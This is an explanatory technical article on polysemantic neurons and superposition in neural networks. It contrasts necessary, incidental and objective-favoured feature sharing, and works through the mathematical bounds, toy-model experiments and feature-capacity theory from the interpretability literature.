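# Necessary and incidental polysemanticity in neural networks

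## Polysemantic neurons and the two explanations for them

A neuron in an artificial neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers examine the internal parts of a trained network to work out how it reaches its outputs. If every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, they could label the neurons one by one and then read the connections between them as steps of a computation. Many neurons can't be labelled this way. The usual explanation is that the network has more to represent than it has neurons, so some neurons must serve several purposes. A newer explanation is that this also happens when there are plenty of neurons, because of the random numbers from which training starts, noise during training, or the path that training happens to take.

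### Neurons, features and directions

A network processes an input in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer with $m$ neurons (width $m$) therefore turns each image or passage of text into a list of $m$ activations, or a point in an $m$-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treated single neurons and combinations of neurons alike, as directions in this activation space. This leaves open whether the directions along the axes are more meaningful than others. In their experience, randomly chosen directions often seem meaningful too, but less often than single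 neurons do.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Most work on polysemanticity assumes that a layer stores each feature as a direction. If an input has $n$ features with strengths $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the layer's activations are the sum

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. A neuron then responds to every feature whose direction has some component along that neuron's axis. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, a polysemantic neuron to several unrelated ones.

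That definition is weak because it relies on a human observer to judge what counts as "unrelated". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead defines features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a person would recognise them. A commenter on the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Its activation would rise both when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix, so a researcher who had never studied thermodynamics would wrongly label it polysemantic.

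### How the observation arose

Early work had to separate polysemantic neurons from neurons that respond to one concept in many forms. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied an image classifier whose output neuron for "grocery store" must fire for rows of produce as well as for a shop front. They took the images that activated a neuron most and sorted them into clusters. They then started from the average image of each cluster and adjusted its pixels to increase the neuron's activation. For output neurons, this produced several clear pictures of one class. For neurons in the hidden layers just before the output, the pictures looked like blends of different things. One neuron produced a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the fifteen images that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may describe it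 best. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether such neurons mixed concepts or whether the clusters were impure, and two further visualisation methods did not settle the question.

A year later, *Feature Visualization* showed a clearer case, a neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the same neuron, number 55 in layer mixed4e, as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argued that these triggers have no hidden element in common, because the images they synthesised to excite the neuron contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a shape that cats and cars share.

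Language models have such neurons as well. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show one from GPT2-Medium, an early OpenAI text model, that reacts strongly to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, which gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent. The rest are not necessarily all polysemantic, because a short explanation can also fail when a neuron has one meaning that is hard to put into words, or no discernible meaning.

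Black and colleagues trace the idea in machine learning back to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. Neuroscientists study a similar but not identical phenomenon in brains, called mixed selectivity. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that mixed selectivity concerns neurons that respond to combinations of the variables in a task. Its proposed benefit, which is unrelated to any shortage of neurons, is that nonlinear mixing makes the activity of a whole population of neurons vary along more dimensions, so that a simple linear readout can tell more combinations apart.

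### Shortage becomes the standard explanation

In artificial networks, however, a shortage of neurons became the standard explanation. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in one layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important uses, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same image.

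The idea is geometrically plausible because a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions that are all at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. A layer can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) later demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks.

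The car circuit is good evidence that the network could separate cars from dogs, since the earlier layer had a clean car neuron. It is weaker evidence that the later layer mixed them because it had run out of room. Nobody had counted how many features that layer needed to hold, so the claim of a shortage was an inference from the mixing.

### A rotated code

Part of the trouble with that inference is that polysemanticity is a fact about neurons, while superposition is a fact about directions. Shi and colleagues separate the two with a layer of two neurons that stores two features. In the simplest code each feature lies along one axis, so that $h_1 = f_1$ and $h_2 = f_2$, and both neurons are monosemantic. Now turn the whole code by 45 degrees:

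$$h_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each neuron now responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features. If $f_1$ stands for "is written in French" and $f_2$ for "mentions a dog", the second neuron fires both for French texts and for texts that mention a dog. The feature directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ have an inner product of zero, so they are still at right angles and neither feature interferes with the other. The layer has also lost no information, because $f_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $f_2 = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$ recover both strengths exactly.

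The rotation's effect on the network depends on what happens to the activations next. If the next step is another weighted sum, adjusting its weights can undo the rotation and leave the network's behavior unchanged. Nothing then distinguishes the neuron axes from any other set of perpendicular directions, so there is no good answer to what one neuron represents. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) notes that polysemantic axes should be expected in such a layer, with or without superposition.

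A ReLU on each neuron makes the axes special. If the features take graded, non-negative strengths, the ReLU leaves the aligned code unchanged but loses information in the rotated code. In the rotated code, an input with $f_1 = f_2 = 1$ gives the activations $(0, \sqrt{2})$, while an input with $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 2$ gives $(-\sqrt{2}, \sqrt{2})$, which the ReLU clips to $(0, \sqrt{2})$, so the later layers receive the same activations for both inputs. A penalty on the sum of absolute activations also makes the axes special, because the penalty for a feature of strength 1 is 1 when the feature lies along an axis and about 1.41 when it lies diagonally between two. A penalty on the sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so it does not favor the axes. A layer has a privileged basis when its architecture or training makes the neuron axes special in this way.

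A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the case of a single ReLU layer that has to multiply two independent numbers $x$ and $y$. A natural method uses the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

and approximates each square with straight-line pieces. Its neurons respond to $x+y$ or to $x-y$, which are the original axes turned by 45 degrees, and so each of them looks polysemantic to anyone testing for $x$ and $y$ separately. One can reply that $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the real features here, and the essay grants that this is partly a matter of perspective.

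When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But overlap between feature directions does not by itself show that a layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: the feature directions have non-zero inner products, and a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. A layer can meet both conditions while leaving some neurons unused. For example, one neuron's activation might rise for French and fall for dogs while the neuron next to it does nothing.

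### Necessary, incidental, or favoured by the objective

The rival explanation predicts an arrangement of that last kind. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argued in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that chance can assign two unrelated features to one neuron before training has properly begun. The initial weights are random, so one neuron may happen to be the best match for both features, and training then strengthens both links. They present this as an addition to the "classic origin story" of shortage. Their earlier research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, calls such sharing incidental because it depends on the random start and the course of training and is not needed for low loss (the measure of error that training reduces).

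The two explanations thus differ on whether a network of the same width could reach the same loss without the sharing. Sharing is *necessary* if every network of that width must have it to reach that loss, and *incidental* if some other solution of the same width has equal or lower loss without it. By this test, the rotated code in a layer without a privileged basis is also incidental, since the aligned code has the same width and loss.

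Suppose that a task needs 100 features, that each feature sits on one neuron, and that the layer has 80 neurons. At least 20 features must be placed on a neuron that already holds another. If training leaves some neurons idle and packs the 100 features onto 65, there are 35 surplus features, of which 20 are necessary and 15 are not, but the count doesn't determine which 20. A shortage of neurons can force some sharing, but it rarely forces a specific pair of features, such as cats and cars, to share. "Necessary" therefore often describes an amount of sharing better than it describes any one neuron. That amount also depends on how much loss is acceptable. If slightly higher error is acceptable, the network can drop the 20 least useful features, and then none of the sharing is necessary.

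These two definitions handle some cases badly. Training seldom minimises error alone, since the objective often includes a penalty, for instance on large activations, and training may inject noise. Sharing can lower the penalty or protect against the noise, even in a layer with ample room to keep the features apart. Such sharing is incidental if judged by error alone, because a separated solution does at least as well. But it depends little on chance and would tend to recur from a new random initialisation. It looks necessary if judged by the full objective, although the layer has enough dimensions to separate the features. It therefore needs its own name, *sharing favoured by the objective*.

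Sparse autoencoders provide an example. Researchers train these auxiliary networks to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction will be monosemantic. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity. If two features at right angles are both present at strength 1, two separate units must each have activation 1, for a total of 2, whereas a single unit pointing midway between them reconstructs the same activations exactly with a total of about 1.41. Even if the autoencoder has units to spare and keeps the two separate ones as well, the penalty is lower with the joint unit whenever both features are present. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) reaches a general version of this conclusion and attributes the mixing to the joint demand for low error and low activity.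 On that analysis, the mixing depends on how often two features occur together, not on whether they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present on 70 per cent of inputs are uncorrelated but coincide on 49 per cent.

Noise can have a similar effect. Bereska and Gavves list it as a hypothesis separate from rotation and superposition. Under this hypothesis, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages a network to spread each feature across several neurons, and those neurons then hold parts of several features.

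### What depends on the cause

Polysemanticity causes the same practical problem whatever produced it. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, Olah and colleagues note, one weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Removing necessary sharing requires a wider layer or some loss of performance, and a researcher who can accept neither has to leave the sharing in place and try to recover the feature directions afterwards. When sharing is incidental, an equally good network of the same size exists without it, so a different initialization or a small intervention during training might remove it without widening the layer or losing performance, provided that training can reach the better arrangement. Widening the layer is a poor remedy for sharing that arises by chance. *Incidental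 polysemanticity* estimates that such sharing persists until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, which for a thousand features means about a million neurons. Where the training objective favours sharing, researchers can change the penalty or noise responsible, but they lose whatever benefit it brought.

The choice of analysis tool also depends on the cause. If a layer has no more features than dimensions and the code is merely rotated, another rotation can give every feature its own axis. No rotation can do that when there are more features than dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that researchers regularly propose methods from older work on "disentangled" representations as solutions to superposition, even though those methods almost always assume a small number of underlying variables and so address only the easier case.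 The paper says superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of polysemanticity in practice, but it gives no concrete demonstration of the other kinds in real models. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

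## Sharing forced by too few dimensions

Arguments for necessary sharing usually start by comparing the number of features with the number of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to argue that when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so neurons must be polysemantic. This assumes that the layer represents every feature. If the input has $n$ features and the layer has $m < n$ neurons, the network can instead drop $n - m$ features, giving them no direction, and keep the other $m$ at right angles. Its neurons can then all be monosemantic. Whether dropping features or letting their directions overlap gives the lower loss depends on how often the features are active, how much each one matters and how later layers use the activations.

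### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two independent features are each present (1) with probability $p$ and absent (0) otherwise, and the layer has one dimension. A shared code stores the first feature as $+1$ and the second as $-1$, and a ReLU reads each one back:

$$h = f_1 - f_2, \qquad \hat f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h).$$

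If only the first feature is present, $h = 1$ and the estimates are $(1, 0)$. If only the second is present, $h = -1$ and the estimates are $(0, 1)$. If neither is present, $h = 0$ and both estimates are 0. The estimates are correct in all three cases. The code fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the readout gives 0 for each. This happens with probability $p^2$ and produces a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and always outputting 0 for the second gives an expected error of $p$. Sharing has the lower error when $2p^2 < p$, or $p < 1/2$. At $p = 0.1$, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 when one feature is dropped.

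The threshold of 1/2 assumes that the model outputs 0 for a dropped feature and that errors on both features count equally. Shi and colleagues note that outputting the dropped feature's mean, $p$, gives a lower error than outputting 0. The error from dropping is then $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 at $p = 0.1$, and the same shared code has a lower error only below $p = 1/3$. If errors on the second feature count a tenth as much as errors on the first, dropping it with an output of 0 gives a weighted error of $0.1p$ and sharing gives $1.1p^2$, so sharing is better only below $p = 1/11$.

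At $p = 0.1$, a one-dimensional layer that responds to only one of the features has an error of at least 0.09, so sharing is necessary only when the target error is below 0.09.

The ReLU is essential here. Whenever one feature is present alone, its interference with the other is negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero. A linear readout can't do that. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, $h$ has variance $2p(1-p)$, and the covariance between them is $p(1-p)$ in size, so the best linear readout explains a share

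$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p) \cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout reaches $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The linear readout's total error is $p(1-p)$, exactly the cost of storing one feature and outputting the mean of the other. With a linear readout, then, sharing gains nothing.

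### The least possible overlap

For larger layers there is a general lower bound on overlap. If each of $n$ features has a direction $w_i$ of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, then

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

To see why, put all the inner products into an $n \times n$ matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in an $m$-dimensional space. The sum of their squares is smallest when those $m$ are equal, so it is at least $n^2/m$. This sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal gives the bound.

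Five features in two dimensions must therefore have a total overlap of at least $5 \times 3/2 = 7.5$. A regular pentagon reaches this minimum. Each direction has two neighbors at 72 degrees, with inner products of 0.31, and two more at 144 degrees, with inner products of −0.81. The squared inner products add up to 1.5 per feature, or 7.5 in all.

The bound sets the minimum total overlap but not how it is distributed among pairs of features. Four features in two dimensions have a minimum total of 4, which they reach when they form two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions, with each feature overlapping only one other. In a wide layer, the overlap can also be spread across many pairs. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum total is 90,000, but there are almost 100 million ordered pairs, so a typical inner product only needs to be about 0.03.

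The error this overlap causes depends on the readout. For uncorrelated features of equal variance $\sigma^2$, Shi and colleagues show that every linear readout leaves a total error of at least $\sigma^2(n-m)$. Dropping $n - m$ features and outputting their means gives this minimum error, so the conclusion from the two-feature case holds in general. Equivalently, the average $R^2$ of a linear readout cannot exceed $m/n$.

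A nonlinear readout can do better, but only on sparse inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colors, placing red, green and blue 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one primary is active, its interference with each of the others is negative and a ReLU removes it. But a dark red with components $(1/3, 0, 0)$ maps to the same point as a salmon with components $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$, so no readout can distinguish them. If at most two primaries are ever active together, each point represents a single color.

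### What trained toy networks did

These calculations show that sharing can pay, but not that training finds such a code. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, tested this with artificial data. Each of $n$ features is 0 with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into $m$ numbers and tries to reconstruct them with the same weights:

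$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by an importance $I_i$.

With five features and two dimensions, the way the network stored the features depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. The shortage of dimensions was the same each time, so it cannot alone explain why features shared dimensions in some runs and not in others.

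A larger experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. A comparison network without the final ReLU kept the five most important features at every level of sparsity. The ReLU network did the same on dense data. As sparsity rose, it stored more features by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, and eventually the most important ones did too. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

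The loss explains this pattern. On inputs where a single feature is active at strength 1, it is

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference. Two features with opposite directions add nothing to the second sum, because the ReLU removes negative values. A slightly negative bias $b_j$ also removes small positive overlaps, but it weakens feature $j$'s own signal. As features become rarer, inputs with several active features become rarer still, so this single-feature loss makes up most of the total.

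Elhage and colleagues also studied the case of two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the second feature's importance. They found sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, dropping the first, and storing both in opposite directions. In a published comment on the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version without biases exactly and found another solution. When both features are important and often active, both weights can settle near $1/\sqrt{2}$. The layer then stores little more than the sum of the two features, and the readout cannot separate them. A shortage of dimensions can therefore produce polysemanticity without superposition, since the layer's one unit responds to both features but neither can be read back.

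### From directions to neurons

The hidden layer in these experiments has no privileged basis, so the experiments concern directions rather than individual neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Chance that a feature is active | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features represented |
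|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

At the top of the table, there are twice as many features as neurons but no polysemantic neurons, because the network ignores half of the features. At the bottom, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Picking the best of 1,000 networks filters out most of the bad luck in initialization, so the table is good evidence about which arrangements lower the loss but weaker evidence about what a single training run produces. However, the paper reports that typical solutions were often similar.

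This network does not need its hidden ReLU. Given a hidden bias, it shifts its neurons into the positive range, where a ReLU changes nothing. A further experiment therefore trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU. Without sharing, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. A network with three features and six neurons learned that arrangement. With 100 features and 40 neurons, all neurons were monosemantic when features were active at least 30 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, a few neurons each served many unimportant features, and at 0.1 per cent every neuron was highly polysemantic. In between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Such a neuron would look monosemantic if judged by its strongest activations.

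Except for the run with three features and six neurons, these experiments gave the network too few neurons or dimensions to keep all the features separate. They show that this shortage, combined with sparsity, can produce sharing, but they were not designed to find sharing that arises when the network has more than enough of them.

Whether a network shares neurons between features also depends on the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features under two different losses. When training minimized squared error, the network computed the ReLU of half the features and ignored the rest. When it minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

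### How wide a layer must be to read its features

Toy networks this small cannot show how the required width grows with the number of features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the layer width needed for a linear readout to recover every feature to within a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ on all inputs where at most $k$ of the $n$ features are active. A width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough, and a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary.

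Choosing feature directions at random gives the sufficient width. If $m$ is of order $(k/\varepsilon)^2 \log n$, then with high probability every pair of directions overlaps by less than $\varepsilon/k$, so $k$ active features add less than $\varepsilon$ of interference to any reading. For the necessary width, Garg and colleagues prove that in a much narrower layer some feature's readout overlaps by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates these $k$ features together adds more than $\varepsilon$ of interference to the reading.

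Because the width grows only with the logarithm of $n$, a layer can store exponentially many features if $k$ stays fixed. This is compatible with the limit of $m/n$ on average $R^2$, because a reading within 0.4 of the truth is enough to tell a 1 from a 0, but for a feature active on one input in a million, small errors on the other inputs can add up to far more than the feature's own variance. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, $k$ grows with the number of features, because every feature has the same fixed chance of being active. The paper's bound then allows the number of features to grow only in proportion to the width, although by a larger factor when features are rarer.

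Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout hardly changes the width that Garg and colleagues require. A ReLU can clean up a reading, as in the two-feature case, but it cannot restore an ordering that the weighted sum has lost. A decoder that searches for a sparse set of features consistent with the activations needs a width only on the order of $k \log(n/k)$, but a single layer of neurons cannot perform this search.

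The factor $k^2$ comes from requiring the guarantee to cover every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead fixes one set of active features and draws the directions at random. Positive and negative interference then largely cancel, and a width of order $k \log n$ is enough with high probability. For a million features, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5, no added noise and a 1 per cent chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 dimensions. The random construction of Garg and colleagues, which covers every combination, needs about 103,000. Both widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for a ReLU readout that only has to identify which features are active. It can handle on the order of $m/\log n$ active features on random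 inputs, but only about $\sqrt{m}$ in the worst case.

Garg and colleagues also show that features can overlap heavily without interfering much. The direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction that stores it, and the reading direction only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that store the other features. In one of their constructions, all the storage directions are nearly parallel because they share a large common component, but a linear readout still recovers every feature.

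### Computing takes more width than storing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that take yes-or-no features and compute $N$ pairwise combinations of them, such as "is written in French and mentions a dog". Order $\log N$ neurons can be enough to store the $N$ results, but computing them takes at least order $\sqrt{N \log N}$ neurons.

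The proof compares the number of bits the weights need with the number they can hold. With suitable weights, the same architecture must be able to compute any such list, so the weights need enough bits to specify the list, on the order of $N \log N$. A few $m \times m$ weight matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight hold on the order of $m^2$ bits, so a layer of width $m$ can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ features. This limit is higher than the number of neurons but far below exponential in $m$.

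Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. In the simplest version, each combination of two inputs has its own random set of neurons. Both inputs feed every neuron in the set, and a bias of −1 keeps the neurons inactive unless both inputs are active. Each neuron belongs to many sets, so it is polysemantic, and averaging over a set reduces the effect of accidental overlaps with other sets. This version allows only two active inputs at a time, and the network size it needs grows exponentially as more are allowed.

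Shi and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle any list, and that a single fixed task can be done with a smaller network. For example, a known construction makes all of the roughly $n^2/2$ pairwise combinations of $n$ features readable with a width of about $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Applying the bounds to trained networks

Applying any of these bounds to a real network requires knowing how many features a layer represents, how many are active together and how accurately later layers need to read them. Adler and Shavit describe the number of features in real models as poorly understood, and *Toy Models of Superposition* lists the sparsity and importance of real features among its open questions. It also notes that the image classifier InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably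 rarer. This fits the prediction that sharing increases with sparsity but does not test it.

Even with those numbers, the overlap bound would give only a minimum. If a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 10,000 features with directions of equal length, the total overlap must be at least 90,000. A much larger total would need a further explanation, which could be that some features matter more than others, the way later layers use the features, or chance.

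The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they do not prove that training finds them. Being able to read a feature from a layer also does not show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues cite a result that a linear readout can recover every pairwise combination of inputs from suitable random, untrained networks. Counting everything that can be read from a layer could therefore greatly overstate how many features compete for its neurons, and how much sharing a shortage of dimensions would explain.

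## How a network divides limited capacity among features

A shortage of dimensions does not determine which features share them. In the toy networks of the previous section, some features had a dimension to themselves, some overlapped, and others got no direction at all. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) assign each feature a capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, and work out how a layer should divide a fixed total capacity among features to minimize the loss.

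### Feature capacity

If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with a length that reflects how strongly the layer represents it, the feature's capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes $j = i$, which contributes $|w_i|^4$. The capacity is therefore 1 when $w_i$ is perpendicular to every other direction, and it falls as other directions overlap with it. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0 by convention. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality", and Shi and colleagues note that features in its trained networks cluster at the values for regular shapes. With directions of length 1, these are:

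| Arrangement | Dimensions | Squared overlap with the other features | Capacity of each feature | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 1 | 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | 2 × 1/4 | 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 3 × 1/9 | 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 1.5 | 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 | 2 |

In each case the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. In general the total can be lower than that, but never higher. For example, two directions at 45 degrees in a plane have capacities of 2/3 each, for a total of 4/3 rather than 2.

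Treating capacity as a measure of linear readout explains the limit. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, $C_i$ is the squared correlation between feature $i$ and the estimate $w_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the layer's activations. The best linear readout explains at least as much of the feature's variance as this estimate. Since the average $R^2$ of linear readouts across the $n$ features cannot exceed $m/n$, the features' capacities cannot add up to more than $m$.

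A direct proof, which Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, set out, needs no assumption about the data. Let $F = \sum_j w_j w_j^\top$, so that the denominator of $C_i$ is $w_i^\top F w_i$. Let $F^+$ be the matrix that inverts $F$ on the space that the features span. The vectors $F^{1/2}w_i$ and $(F^+)^{1/2}w_i$ have the inner product $|w_i|^2$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Squaring both sides and dividing by the denominator of $C_i$ gives

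$$C_i \le w_i^\top F^+ w_i.$$

The right-hand side, summed over all features, equals the trace of $F^+F$. This trace is the number of dimensions the features span, so it is at most $m$.

Scherlis and colleagues also prove that in any layer that reaches the limit, the features fall into blocks, and directions in different blocks are perpendicular. Within a block, the directions are spread evenly, in the sense that $\sum_j w_j w_j^\top$ is a multiple of the identity, and each feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length.

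Trained toy networks come close to this limit. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 ReLU autoencoders on 1,024 equally important features, with widths from 16 to 512 and sparsity from 0 to 99 per cent. Total capacity stayed close to the width, falling slightly short when features were very sparse. They verified this only in toy models, and networks trained on other tasks can leave much more capacity unused. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), eight-neuron networks had an average total capacity of only 1.9 on the smallest logic problems.

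Capacity describes the geometry of the feature directions, so it does not show how well a nonlinear readout can recover a feature. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2 however rare it is, but at $p = 0.1$ the ReLU readout of the previous section explains 89 per cent of its variance. Capacity also does not show whether individual neurons are polysemantic, because rotating a code leaves every capacity unchanged. Features with a full dimension each can still be mixed in every neuron.

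### The allocation rule

Let $L(C_1, \dots, C_n)$ be the lowest loss the layer can reach with a given set of capacities. The marginal benefit of capacity for feature $i$ is $-\partial L/\partial C_i$, the rate at which the loss falls as $C_i$ increases. If two features have capacities strictly between 0 and 1 but different marginal benefits, moving a small amount of capacity $\varepsilon$ from the feature with the lower benefit to the one with the higher benefit reduces the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the difference. At the optimum, all features with fractional capacity must therefore have the same marginal benefit. A feature with a whole dimension may have a higher marginal benefit because its capacity cannot increase, and a feature with zero capacity may have a lower one because its capacity cannot decrease.

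This argument relies on two assumptions: extra capacity never raises the loss, and every way of dividing $m$ into numbers between 0 and 1 corresponds to some set of directions. Scherlis and colleagues prove the second assumption for their definition of capacity. The rule would also work with any other definition that satisfies both assumptions.

When features have equal marginal benefits, whether sharing is optimal depends on how returns change with capacity. Suppose two identical features split one dimension evenly. If returns diminish, each additional unit of capacity helps less than the one before, so moving some from one feature to the other reduces the total benefit, and the even split is best. If returns increase, moving capacity raises the total benefit, which keeps growing with each further transfer until one feature has the whole dimension and the other has none.

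The same holds in larger layers. If every feature has increasing returns, the best allocation gives $m$ features a dimension each and drops the rest, so there is no superposition even though features outnumber dimensions.

### Returns in a quadratic network

To find out which kind of returns occurs, Scherlis and colleagues analyze a network that they can solve exactly. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squares,

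$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i x_i^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each of its $m$ neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results and a bias:

$$\hat y = \sum_{a=1}^{m} \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ai} x_i\Big)^2 + b.$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$. The network could compute the target exactly if it had $n$ neurons, one for each feature, but with fewer it has to approximate. Unlike the autoencoder in *Toy Models of Superposition*, this network uses its neurons for computation.

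The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same raw kurtosis $\kappa = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which is 3 for a Gaussian. With the best choice of bias, the expected squared error is

$$L = (\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(|w_i|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the error from giving the squares $x_i^2$ the wrong weights. The second arises because squaring a weighted sum also produces products $x_i x_j$, which the target does not contain. Kurtosis affects only the first sum, because the variance of $x_i^2$ is $\kappa - 1$, whereas the product of two independent features has variance 1 whatever their kurtosis. Heavier-tailed features therefore increase the error from neglecting a feature relative to the error from interference.

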